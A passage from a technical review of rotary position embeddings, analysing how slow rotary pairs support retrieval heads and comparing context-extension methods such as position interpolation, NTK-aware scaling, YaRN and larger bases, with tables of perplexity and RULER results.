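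Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in other heads from the same layers left recall at 1.00. Zeroing them in the 30 retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text from 2.17 to 2.19, or 0.9 percent. So the damage occurs only in retrieval heads and mostly affects retrieval, but Bayram reports these two controls only for 16 coordinates, where the model still answers most questions. The large loss in recall comes at 32, and nobody has checked whether the effect on ordinary text stays small there.

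In Qwen2.5-7B, the same intervention did far more harm. With 16 slow coordinates zeroed, recall was 0.28, 0.34 and 0.305 in three runs. The effect was also less specific. Perplexity rose by about 10 percent, and zeroing the coordinates in non-retrieval heads lowered recall to an average of 0.92.

One further run at 8,192 tokens gave 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the matching run at 4,096. Bayram takes this as evidence that the dependence grows with text length. But even with 200 questions at each length, a gap of six points would appear by chance about one time in seven.

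### How many heads the test covers

Thirty heads are about half of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B but little more than a third of those in OLMo-2, so the two results are not directly comparable. Bayram therefore varied the number of heads in two other models, zeroing an eighth of the coordinates in each head. The last column shows how much lower recall was than after zeroing the same number of fast coordinates:

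| Model | Share of retrieval heads altered | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.69 |

A test on 30 heads would have suggested that Mistral doesn't need its slow coordinates. The retrieval heads evidently can substitute for one another, and the model fails only when too few of them still work.

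With about half of the retrieval heads altered, all five models that Bayram tested did worse without slow coordinates than without fast ones, by between 0.125 (OLMo-2) and 0.72 (Qwen2.5-7B). In Mistral's control test, however, zeroing slow coordinates in the supposed non-retrieval heads reduced recall to zero, a larger loss than zeroing them in the retrieval heads caused. When Bayram chose the heads with the stricter detector, which follows attention from the correct answer back to the needle, the retrieval heads accounted for the entire loss and the control stayed at 1.00, so the simpler detector had probably missed the heads that matter for recall.

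That explanation is plausible but rests on a single run, and the preprint's own figures are inconsistent. For what looks like the same test on Mistral, one table has a loss of 0.14 and a control of 0.00, while another has 0.205 and 0.585. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two tables have 0.72 and 0.925. The direction of the effect is fairly reliable, because it is the same everywhere and agrees with Chiang and Yogatama, but the sizes are not reliable.

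### Deleting a coordinate and deleting its rotation

A result from Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict all this. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, they took trained models and switched off the rotation of the slowest pairs in every head, without retraining. Those coordinates still entered the dot product, but position no longer affected them (NoPE). Perplexity on Wikipedia text of 4,096 tokens often didn't change, and they suggest that these slow coordinates might not contribute to performance.

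That doesn't follow, because the two interventions remove different things. If φ is the angle between query and key before rotation, a pair contributes

- |q| · |k| · cos(mθ − φ) when it is intact,
- |q| · |k| · cos φ without its rotation,
- 0 when both of its coordinates are zero.

For a slow pair at a moderate distance, mθ is close to zero, so the first two values are nearly the same. Zeroing, however, deletes the match between query and key along with the rotation. The table shows the contribution for a query and key of length 1 that point the same way, with a base of 500,000 and 128 coordinates:

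| Pair | Intact, 2,048 tokens away | Intact, 65,536 tokens away | Without rotation | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.97 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.99 | −0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 56 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B both have this base and head size. Oka and colleagues switched off the rotation in the slowest quarter of Llama-3's pairs (48 to 63), and Bayram zeroed the same 32 coordinates in OLMo-2's retrieval heads. These pairs turn by at most 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so the scores stay almost the same without rotation. Zeroing the coordinates removes everything they contributed to the match.

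The size of the missing rotation explains most of what Oka and colleagues measured. The table gives the largest angle by which any pair in the slowest quarter turns within 4,096 tokens, calculated from the base:

| Model | Base | Largest missing rotation | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, slowest quarter without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 7° | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 500,000 | 12° | 2.29 | 2.29 |
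| Gemma 7B | 10,000 | 235° | 2.52 | 81.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 235° | 2.54 | above 100 |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 7° | 2.84 | 46.36 |

Switching off half of Llama-3's pairs removes rotations of up to 332 degrees, and its perplexity rises to 84.50.

Phi-3 is the exception, with perplexity reaching 46.11 even when only the slowest tenth of the pairs lose their rotation. Oka and colleagues attribute this to the model's block-sparse attention, which lets each head see only some of the earlier tokens and may make it more dependent on slow pairs for position. But the missing rotation in that tenth is only about one degree, which should hardly change any score. The result for a version of Llama-2 extended to 64,000 tokens with YaRN is also puzzling. YaRN slows these pairs by a factor of 16, so removing their rotation should do less harm than in the original model. Yet altering a tenth of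 the pairs raises perplexity from 2.81 to 5.08, compared with 2.54 to 2.58 in the original. A mistake about which coordinates or frequencies the test changed would explain both results, but this is a guess.

A retrieval failure also may not show up in perplexity, so these results do not prove that needle-test scores would stay the same. For Llama-3 and Qwen3 at 4,096 tokens, the small angles are a better reason to expect unchanged scores.

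### Position or content

Bayram thinks retrieval needs the slow coordinates because they encode long-range position. Barbero and colleagues think these coordinates mainly carry content, because distance affects them least. Zeroing them should harm retrieval under either interpretation, so the masking tests alone can't show which is correct.

The rotation angles make the sharp fall in recall much easier to explain as a loss of content matching than as a loss of positional information. In Bayram's main test the needle was always in the middle of the text, about 2,000 tokens before the question. At that distance the slowest 32 coordinates of OLMo-2 have turned by 6 degrees or less, and the slowest 16 by about 1 degree. Coordinates that barely change over the whole text carry little information about a token's position. They can still carry some, because if the query and key start at right angles,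 the contribution of pair 48 grows with distance and reaches about a fifth of its maximum at 4,096 tokens. But the needle never moved, so such a signal would have been of little use in this task.

The same holds for the run at 8,192 tokens, where Qwen2.5's base of 1,000,000 still keeps the 16 slowest coordinates within 3 degrees of their starting angle. If the extra loss is real, the more likely cause is that the needle has a weaker match and has to outscore twice as many other tokens.

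Barbero and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens. Models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs never rotated reached a perplexity of 4.441 on Wikipedia text, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE. The improvement is small, but if the rotation of these pairs carried important information about position, we would expect perplexity to rise without it.

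Hong and colleagues offer the best evidence for the other reading. For each query and the 100 tokens with the highest attention scores, they calculated a "dominant dimension", the average of the pair numbers weighted by each pair's contribution. In some heads, this number changed steadily with distance. They call these positional heads, but Barbero and colleagues use that name for different heads, which attend to a fixed distance.

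Hong and colleagues then plotted the dominant dimension for Llama-2 without the rotation. Up to 4,096 tokens, the curves looked much the same as before. If the dominant pair tracks distance without rotation, rotation can't be the cause. The pattern may come from content, for instance because a head attends to nearby and distant tokens for different reasons. The measure is also coarse, because two equally strong pairs, 10 and 60, would average to 35 even if pair 35 contributed nothing.

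Masking the positional heads gave mixed results. Hong and colleagues lengthened the window of one model with Self-Extend, which reuses trained distances for remote tokens. On texts of more than 8,000 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, masking the top 5 percent of these heads lowered the model's score from 40.21 to 7.91, while masking random heads lowered it to 36.97. In a model extended by CLEX, which learns how to scale the frequencies, masking the top heads lowered the score from 28.00 to 27.17, while masking random heads lowered it to 22.22. Hong and colleagues don't check whether their positional heads are retrieval heads.

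At a few thousand tokens, retrieval heads seem to use slow pairs to match content almost independently of position. This stops being true in much longer texts. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't single out a token by content at every distance, because the pair eventually turns far enough to spoil any match. The theorem covers only one pair and doesn't give the distance at which this happens, but the table of contributions provides a rough guide. With a base of 500,000, a perfect match in pair 48 raises the score at 2,048 tokens and lowers it by almost as much at 65,536, while the contribution of pair 63 is nearly unchanged. As the text grows, fewer pairs can carry content over its whole length.

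*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the interpretation that slow rotary pairs carry content. It proposes selecting the tokens that a retrieval head should attend to by comparing queries and keys only in those pairs, which requires less computation than comparing them in all pairs.

### Where the high-norm band forms

In the heads that Barbero and colleagues examined, the large values were often concentrated in one or a few slow pairs, which appear as a band when plotted over the text. Oka and colleagues looked for such bands in more models. For each token they found the pair in which the key vector is longest, took the pair that came up most often in each head, and averaged its number over all heads and layers. They then proposed a formula for the result:

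band ≈ (d/2) · log_b(L / 3.657)

Here L is the length of the training window. The formula comes from finding the pair whose cosine has the highest variance over that window. The variance is near zero for a very slow pair and about 0.5 for a fast one. It peaks at 0.54 for a pair that turns by 3.657 radians, or 210 degrees, within the window. Because this peak is only slightly above 0.5, the criterion hardly distinguishes this pair from any faster one, so it only weakly explains why a band forms there.

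| Model | Base | Training window | Predicted band | Measured band | After extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (128 pairs) | 10,000 | 8K | 107 | 116.7 | |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 4K | 49 | 53.5 | 51.9 (YaRN) |
| Llama-3-8B | 500,000 | 8K | 38 | 43.4 | 40.5 (Llama 3.1's method) |
| Phi-3 Small | 1,000,000 | 8K | 36 | 36.7 | 39.3 (LongRoPE) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 40K | 43 | 51.0 | |

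The predicted pair numbers are close to the measured ones, but the frequencies differ much more because frequency changes exponentially with the pair number. In Qwen3, the pair predicted by the formula turns by about 210 degrees within the training window, while a pair at the measured position turns by less than 40. The measured bands are slower than predicted in all five models, as one would expect if they carry content. They aren't in the very slowest pairs, though, so some sensitivity to distance may be useful to the model.

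To separate the effects of base and window, Oka and colleagues trained small models with windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. With a base of 10,000, the band moved from pair 30 to 46 and then 52 as the window grew. With a base of 1,000,000, it was at pairs 15, 11 and 12, so it didn't follow the window. The formula gives pair 29 for the 2,048-token window, where the band was at 12. They checked the formula in these models only for a base equal to the window, where it works well. A larger base clearly moves the band to a lower pair number, but the exact rule is less certain than the paper suggests.

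In the one small model they followed through training, the band was absent after the first pass through the data, present by the sixth, and stable from then on. It also stays in roughly the same place after context extension (last column of the table), which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that YaRN hardly changes which pairs dominate. YaRN does make these pairs rotate more slowly. Pair 52 of Llama-2, for example, turns by 132 degrees over 4,096 tokens in the original model, and over 65,536 tokens after YaRN slows it by a factor of 16. A head that uses this pair therefore has the same range of angles in both windows.

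Retrieval doesn't necessarily depend on a pair with a high norm. When Bayram zeroed the 16 coordinates with the largest query weights in OLMo-2's retrieval heads, recall stayed at 1.00. Those weights are not quite the same as the vector lengths that define the band, but both measure a coordinate's typical size. Retrieval can also need the slowest coordinates even when they are small.

### Setting the base to the training length

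Setting the base equal to the training window moves the band to the slowest pairs. Oka and colleagues recommend this setting for models that must handle texts longer than those they trained on. In their small models with a window of 512 tokens, a base of 512 gave a perplexity of 19.58 at 512 tokens, slightly worse than the 19.39 for a base of 10,000. At 2,512 tokens, the perplexities were 24.20 and 84.45, respectively. After YaRN extended the window to 1,512 tokens, a model whose base equaled its training window scored 20.51 on texts of 15,512 tokens, while those with bases from 10,000 to 1,000,000 scored between 36 and 67.

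The recommendation to use a matched base is doubtful for retrieval. With such a base, even the slowest rotary pair turns by about 60 degrees within the training window, which halves its contribution to a perfect match, so no pair is nearly independent of position. Men and colleagues had already found that a model with a base of 500 had low perplexity but could not retrieve information.

Needle tests by Oka and colleagues show a milder form of the problem. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model with a base of 10,000 found the needle anywhere in its window but failed beyond it. The model with a base of 1,024 also failed inside the window when the needle was near the beginning, farthest from the question. With a base of 10,000, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by less than 7 degrees over the window, so distance barely weakens a match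 in that pair.

Raising the base to 8,192 at test time let the model trained with a base of 1,024 find needles up to 2,048 tokens, most needles at around 4,096, and some as far as 7,168. Oka and colleagues conclude that a model with a matched base can reach well beyond its training length. But they didn't raise the base at test time for the model trained with a base of 10,000, so the longer reach may come from the change at test time and have little to do with the base used in training.

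## How each extension method changes a head's matching score

Retrieval heads depend on the slow pairs, which are also the ones that reach untrained angles when the text gets longer. All the common extension methods slow these pairs down, but they differ in how they treat the fast pairs, which other heads use to find the previous token. The comparison below uses a head like those in Llama-2-7B, with d = 128 and b = 10,000, and a window that grows from L = 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, so s = 8. Before extension, pair 0 turns by 1 radian per token, pair 32 by 0.01 and pair 63 by 0.000115.

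### Position interpolation

Chen and colleagues divide every position by s before the rotation, so the head computes

new score(m) = old score(m/s)

Dividing every frequency by s has the same effect. The three pairs now turn by 0.125, 0.00125 and 0.0000144 radians per token. In all 64 pairs, a key 30,000 tokens away gets the angles that a key 3,750 tokens away had in training.

Most distances no longer correspond to whole numbers, though. The previous token is now at distance 1/8, which never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't produce extreme scores. Between two neighbouring whole distances, the score stays close to the straight line that joins the two trained scores. Before the division by √d, it can deviate from that line by at most

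d · h / (32 ln b)

where h is the largest product |q| · |k| in any pair. For the example head this is 0.43h. Chen and colleagues point out that their bound is about 600 times smaller than the one Su and colleagues had derived for attention scores in general. But one bound limits a deviation from a line and the other limits a whole score, so 600 isn't the factor by which errors shrink.

The theorem also implies that the score at distance 1/8 has to be close to seven eighths of the old score at distance 0 plus one eighth of the old score at distance 1. The drawback is that a head that used to score the previous token far above the current one now gives them similar scores.

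### NTK-aware scaling

NTK-aware scaling first appeared in a Reddit post by the user bloc97. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to Peng and colleagues, work based on this theory showed that networks have trouble learning fine detail from an input with few dimensions, such as a single position number, unless its encoding contains high frequencies. Position interpolation removes the highest frequencies. This suggests slowing the slow pairs and leaving the fast ones unchanged, though the argument is an analogy, not a proof about attention heads.

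A larger base does this. It leaves pair 0 unchanged, and the formula for the new base b′ makes the slowest pair slow by exactly s:

b′^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s, which gives b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

In the example, b′ is about 82,700. Pair i slows by a factor of 8^(i/63), which is 1 for pair 0, 2.9 for pair 32 and 8 for pair 63. Their frequencies become 1, 0.0035 and 0.0000144.

Only pair 63 slows by the full factor of 8, so the other slow pairs still rotate somewhat beyond their trained range. Pair 55 turned by at most 86 degrees in training and now reaches 112 degrees at 32,768 tokens, where a perfect match lowers the score instead of raising it. Pair 46, the fastest of the 18 pairs that never completed a turn in training, leaves its trained range at about 18,700 tokens. Keeping all 18 within range up to 32,768 tokens would require a base of about 180,000, more than twice what the formula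 gives.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that in practice s has to be higher than the intended extension. Scaling with s = 8 should in theory extend LLaMA 7B's window from 2,048 tokens to 16,384, but the first slow pair leaves its range at about 7,900 tokens. Their measurements are consistent with this calculation. Without further training, perplexity was 4.24 at 8,192 tokens and above 10 at 16,384.

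Two papers contain misprints that could cause errors when implementing these formulas. Peng and colleagues give position interpolation as s · m in one place, although their appendix has the correct m/s. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) leaves s out of the NTK-aware formula, and the printed version would raise a base of 10,000 only to about 11,600.

### NTK-by-parts and YaRN

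NTK-by-parts, also from bloc97, sets each pair's frequency according to how many turns the pair completed in the original window:

r_i = L / λ_i

Pairs with many turns don't need to slow down, while pairs with less than one turn must slow by the full factor s to stay within range. A ramp connects the two groups:

- γ = 0 if r_i < α
- γ = 1 if r_i > β
- γ = (r_i − α) / (β − α) in between

new θ_i = (1 − γ) · θ_i / s + γ · θ_i

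For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32. With these values, pairs 0 to 20 in the example keep their frequencies, pairs 46 to 63 slow by a factor of 8, and pairs 21 to 45 fall in between. Pair 32 completed 6.5 turns in training, so γ is 0.18 and its new frequency is 0.0028.

The shape of the ramp is a matter of convenience. Peng and colleagues say that blending the wavelengths instead of the frequencies would also work. For pair 32, that would give a frequency of 0.0015, which is much closer to position interpolation. *MrRoPE* (2026) questions the linear blend in the middle pairs and proposes distributing the slowing differently. It reports better results than YaRN on long texts without further training.

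YaRN uses the same frequencies as NTK-by-parts and adds an attention temperature t. The head divides its scores by t before softmax, and for Llama models

√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

For s = 8 the right-hand side is 1.21, and every score is multiplied by its square, 1.46. This offsets the competition from the additional keys in a longer text. If the matching key again scores 6 and all others score 1, its share of the attention weight falls from 3.6 percent with 4,000 other keys to 0.5 percent with 32,000. YaRN's temperature widens the margin from 5 to 7.3, which brings the share back up to 4.4 percent, though a smaller original margin would gain less.

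Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different temperatures on LLaMA models of four sizes, without training them further, and fitting a curve to the values that gave the lowest perplexity. When they tested 896 documents of 16,000 tokens with s = 8, the best temperature was mostly the same across documents and across positions within them. They didn't choose the formula for retrieval, and it applies to every head, including those that should spread their attention widely.

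All these methods normally use one fixed s, even for short inputs. Dynamic scaling instead sets s to the current text length divided by L, with a minimum of 1, so a text that fits the original window is processed exactly as before. Beyond L, the score between the same two tokens keeps changing as the text grows. Software that stores keys to save computation therefore has to store them unrotated and rotate them again whenever s changes.

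### Choosing a much larger base

Teams at Meta raised the base well beyond what the NTK-aware formula suggests. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2023) extended Llama 2 with a base of 500,000 and trained the 7B and 13B models on sequences of 32,768 tokens, the same extension as in the example. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) used a base of 1,000,000 and sequences of 16,384 tokens.

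Xiong and colleagues believed that RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens too much, and chose a larger base to reduce this decay. Rozière and colleagues likewise mention a bias towards short distances. Both groups wanted distant keys to lose less of their score, whereas the NTK-aware formula is designed only to keep the slowest pair within its trained range.

With a base of 500,000, pair 63 rotates 47 times more slowly, so a key 30,000 tokens away has the same angle in that pair as a key about 640 tokens away had before. With a base of 1,000,000, the pair rotates 93 times more slowly, and the equivalent distance is about 320 tokens.

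The wide margin may explain how Code Llama handles texts much longer than its training texts. With a base of 1,000,000, all 18 slow pairs stay within the angles covered in Llama 2's training until the distance reaches about 112,000 tokens. Rozière and colleagues report stable behaviour up to 100,000 tokens, and Peng and colleagues measured the 7B model's perplexity at 2.54 at 98,304 tokens and 2.71 at 131,072. The rise is where we would expect it from the calculated distance of 112,000 tokens, but this is only one model family, and the additional training may also have affected where the rise happens.

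Other teams have tested bases larger than the formula gives. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes extending Llama-3-8B, whose base is 500,000, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The formula gives about 4 million, but 8 million worked better. For the next extension, to 512,000 tokens, the formula gives about 64 million, and the final model uses 128 million. At the 64,000-token stage, a base of 8 million keeps pairs 48 to 63 within their trained range, while the formula's value does so only for pair 63. This plausibly explains the improvement, though the experiment doesn't test it.

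The formula worked well enough in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text. The paper raised the base from 1 million to 4 million to extend the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, as the formula suggests. It also tested bases of 2 million and 8 million and found no need for aggressive scaling.

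### The example head under every method

The table gives the rotation per token in radians:

| Method | Pair 0 | Pair 32 | Pair 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged RoPE | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000115 |
| Position interpolation | 0.125 | 0.00125 | 0.0000144 |
| NTK-aware scaling (base 82,700) | 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0000144 |
| NTK-by-parts and YaRN | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.0000144 |
| Base 500,000 | 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0000025 |
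| Base 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0000012 |

The next table applies these frequencies to keys one token and 30,000 tokens away. The last column is the average contribution of the eight slowest pairs (56 to 63) when query and key have length 1 and point the same way in each pair. It leaves out YaRN's temperature.

| Method | Angle in pair 0, one token away | Angle in pair 63, 30,000 tokens away | Average match in the slowest pairs, 30,000 tokens away |
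|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged RoPE | 57° | 198° | −0.10 |
| Position interpolation | 7° | 25° | 0.71 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 57° | 25° | 0.61 |
| NTK-by-parts and YaRN | 57° | 25° | 0.71 |
| Base 500,000 | 57° | 4° | 0.98 |

Without extension, the slowest pairs slightly lower the score of a perfect match 30,000 tokens away, so a retrieval head that relies on them can no longer use them to detect the match. Position interpolation and YaRN restore the value that the same match had at 3,750 tokens in the original model. NTK-aware scaling restores a little less because of the overshoot. A base of 500,000 makes the match almost as strong as if the key were next to the query.

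Pair 32 has little effect on whether the head can find its target. It completes at least four full turns over 30,000 tokens under every method, so at this range it behaves like a fast pair.

Only position interpolation keeps each combination of angles close to one that occurred in training. Under YaRN, a key 30,000 tokens away keeps its original fast-pair angles but gets the slow-pair angles of a key 3,750 tokens away. No key had this combination in training. If this mismatch were very harmful, YaRN would do badly without further training.

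### How much training each method needs

Peng and colleagues tested the four interpolation methods on LLaMA 7B with and without further training. They used s = 16, for an extension from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, and measured perplexity on mathematical texts. The unmodified model scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens. Each cell gives the value before training, then the value after 400 steps:

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
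|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | above 100 → 5.70 | above 100 → 3.97 | above 100 → 3.57 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 5.23 → 4.39 | 6.85 → 3.21 | above 10 → 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 6.04 → 4.14 | above 10 → 3.12 | above 10 → 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 → 4.19 | 3.66 → 3.09 | 3.45 → 2.77 |

At this scale, position interpolation is unusable without training. NTK-aware scaling works without training over part of the new window, but even training doesn't fully fix the end of the window, where slow pairs go outside their pretraining range. Peng and colleagues write that trained NTK-aware models do worse than trained interpolation models, but in their table this is true only at the full length.

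YaRN works at every length without training, so the unfamiliar combination of angles can't harm ordinary prediction much. YaRN differs from NTK-by-parts only in its temperature. The temperature makes a large difference before training and almost none afterwards, probably because a trained model can learn to widen its score margins.

Using YaRN without training is better than no extension, but it doesn't replace training. Perplexity may make it seem better than it is. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), models that used YaRN without training scored far below models trained with it. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that YaRN without training improved performance on long inputs in a model with a base of 500,000, whose slow pairs had turned very little in training.

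Developers who choose a much larger base have always done a good deal of training too, so it is harder to say how much training the method needs. Xiong and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens. Code Llama's long-text stage used about 6 billion tokens for the 7B model and 20 billion for the 13B model, going by the reported steps and batch sizes. The YaRN run that extended Llama-2-7B to 64,000 tokens used about 1.7 billion.

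### Does interpolation blur the previous token?

A retrieval head that doesn't use its own fast pairs may still depend on those of an earlier head, which may have to prepare the keys. Suppose the model is repeating the sandwich needle and has just written "Dolores". To continue, a head must find the word that came after "Dolores" in the input, which is "Park". The representation of "Park" contains information about the previous word only if an earlier head has attended one token back and copied it there.

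*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this division of labour in a small model with two attention layers. The first layer uses position to attend to the previous token, and the second uses the result to find the right continuation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that circuit analysis has confirmed this dependence but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. One of the previous-token heads that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, so every later layer could use its output.

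Suppose such a head uses pair 0, and the angle between its query and key gives the highest score one token back. If the query and key each have length 1 in that pair, the pair contributes 0.54 for the current token, 1.00 for the previous token and 0.54 for the token two back. After position interpolation with s = 8 and no training, those contributions become 0.54, 0.64 and 0.73, and the maximum moves to eight tokens back.

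Training can rotate the query so that the score peaks at the previous token again, but the tokens on either side then score only 0.008 lower, compared with 0.46 before the extension. To restore the old margin with this pair, the product of the query and key lengths would have to grow almost sixtyfold. NTK-aware scaling, YaRN and a larger base do not change pair 0, and YaRN also leaves the next 20 pairs unchanged.

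Xiong and colleagues give a similar argument for the whole vector. They estimate how far the embedding moves from one token to the next, which for a large head is about 1/ln b, or 1/(s ln b) with position interpolation. They compare 0.076 for a base of 500,000 with 0.027 for interpolation, and suspect that this difference explains why the larger base did better in their tests. The 0.027 is for s = 4, but they trained with s = 8, which gives 0.014 and roughly doubles the ratio between the two methods.

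*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) makes the more general point that slower frequencies cover a wider range but distinguish nearby positions less well. Interpolation should therefore work well for relations whose distance grows with the length of the text and badly for those whose distance stays fixed, such as the relation between a token and the one before it.

The idea that interpolation weakens retrieval by blurring previous-token heads is still an inference from the rotation angles and what is known about induction. None of these studies measured previous-token heads before and after interpolation. The closest measurement is by Zhong and colleagues, who compared the attention patterns of extended versions of Llama-2-7B with those of the original on texts of 2,048 tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 1.29 for position interpolation,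 0.05 for YaRN and 0.06 for a larger base. This order fits the inference, but the comparison doesn't separate previous-token heads from others. There is also an error in either the calculation or its description, because this divergence can't exceed 1 under its usual definition.

When training is brief, YaRN also preserves performance on short tasks better than position interpolation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the original LLaMA 7B scored 77.8. After the 400 training steps described above, it scored 70.2 with position interpolation and 77.2 with YaRN.

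With more training, the damage mostly disappears. Chen and colleagues extended the same model by the same factor with interpolation, but trained on about five times as many tokens. Its perplexity on books at 2,048 tokens was 7.23, compared with 7.20 for the original. Xiong and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 80 billion tokens with s = 8, and HellaSwag scores were 76.65 for interpolation and 76.73 for the larger base. If interpolation does blur the previous token, training evidently compensates, perhaps by making queries and keys longer. These results are from short tasks and don't establish whether retrieval recovers as fully.

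YaRN has a good record on short texts, with one exception: *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that applying it to Mistral-7B with s = 4 raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37. Peng and colleagues found a much smaller rise in LLaMA 7B, from 4.05 to 4.19, at the same s and 2,048 tokens. The Mistral experiment is preliminary, and a rise this large suggests a fault in the setup more than a property of YaRN.

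### Settings in recent open models

Bayram calls a larger base, refined by NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, the dominant recipe for context extension. Several models from 2025 and 2026 fit this description, but a newer variation changes only some layers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending Mellum 2's window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens by applying YaRN only in the global layers, where a token can attend to the whole text. In the other layers, each token attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the distances between tokens that attend to each other don't grow with the context, and the original frequencies remain suitable.

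For some other models the settings come second-hand, from *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey.

| Model | Reported change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mellum 2 | YaRN in global layers only, 8,192 to 131,072 tokens | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 3 | Position interpolation in global layers only | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |
| OLMo 3 | Also rescales only the global layers | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |
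| Hunyuan-A13B | Base from 500,000 to 2 million, 32,000 to 64,000 tokens | Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Larger base up to 32,000 tokens, then YaRN and dual chunk attention up to 128,000 | *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* |
| MiMo-7B | Base from 10,000 to 64,000, up to 32,000 tokens | *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* |

Dual chunk attention, which Qwen3 combines with YaRN, splits a long text into chunks and reuses small position numbers. The MiMo base of 64,000 is doubtful because it is far below the other bases used at that length, and it may be missing a zero. The survey also says that Llama 3.1 uses YaRN, but Oka and colleagues list a separate scaling method for it.

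Hunyuan's new base is about twice what the NTK-aware formula gives for a doubled window. The 64,000-token extension of Llama-3-8B also uses a base about twice the formula's value, so some developers seem to treat the formula as a minimum.

Rescaling only the global layers also avoids much of the possible blurring. Previous-token heads need only a short attention window, so those in sliding-window layers can keep their original frequencies while retrieval heads in the global layers use slower ones. This could be why plain interpolation works for Gemma 3, though the Mellum report doesn't examine individual heads.

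The report compares three recipes on RULER. YaRN in the global layers did better than either a larger base in all layers or an unchanged base. A formatting error lowered some of the scores, so the Mellum team relies only on the ranking. The winning recipe differs from the larger base in both its method and the layers it changes, so without a run that applies YaRN to every layer, we can't tell from the ranking which of the two explains the better result.

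## Measured reach and reliability after extension

Reach is the longest distance over which a model still retrieves, and reliability is how often it succeeds within that distance. An average over many text lengths mixes the two. A model that always succeeds up to 32,000 tokens and always fails from there to 64,000 averages 50 percent, the same as one that succeeds half the time at every length. In the experiments below, the scale factor largely determines reach, while reliability depends more on training and on how many other passages resemble the target.

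### Reach and the scale factor

Zhong and colleagues extended Llama-2-7B separately with position interpolation (s = 16), YaRN (s = 16) and a rotary base of 1,000,000, which they call NTK. On mathematical texts, perplexity stayed low up to about 62,000 tokens with position interpolation and YaRN, and up to 128,000 with the larger base. These limits roughly match those calculated from the rotation angles. The slow pairs stay within their trained range up to 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 tokens with s = 16, and up to about 112,000 with a base of 1,000,000.

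Needle tests were harder. All the extended models passed more of them than the original model, but they failed more often as the texts grew, and failed almost every test at the greatest lengths. Position interpolation helped Llama-2-13B more than the 7B model, and a 3-billion-parameter model passed only a few of the longer tests. Zhong and colleagues show these results as heat maps without success rates, so the methods can't be ranked precisely from them.

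Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, give exact scores. They started every run from the same copy of Llama-2-7B, aimed for a window of 32,768 tokens in most runs, and trained each model on 1 billion tokens of the long-text mixture that Fu and colleagues had designed. The table shows average scores, in percent, on the 13 tasks of RULER:

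| Method | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 84.56 | 76.04 | 69.64 | 57.66 | 0.00 |
| YaRN | 79.12 or 50.18 | 65.60 | 54.21 | 36.95 | 0.00 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 86.58 | 77.75 | 70.01 | 59.42 | 46.26 |
| NTK-aware scaling, trained on 65,536 tokens | 86.60 | 76.34 | 69.56 | 60.03 | 49.31 |
| NTK-aware scaling, no further training | 81.14 | 44.45 | 14.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

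YaRN has two possible scores at 4,096 tokens because two tables in the paper swap its result with that of another method, CLEX.

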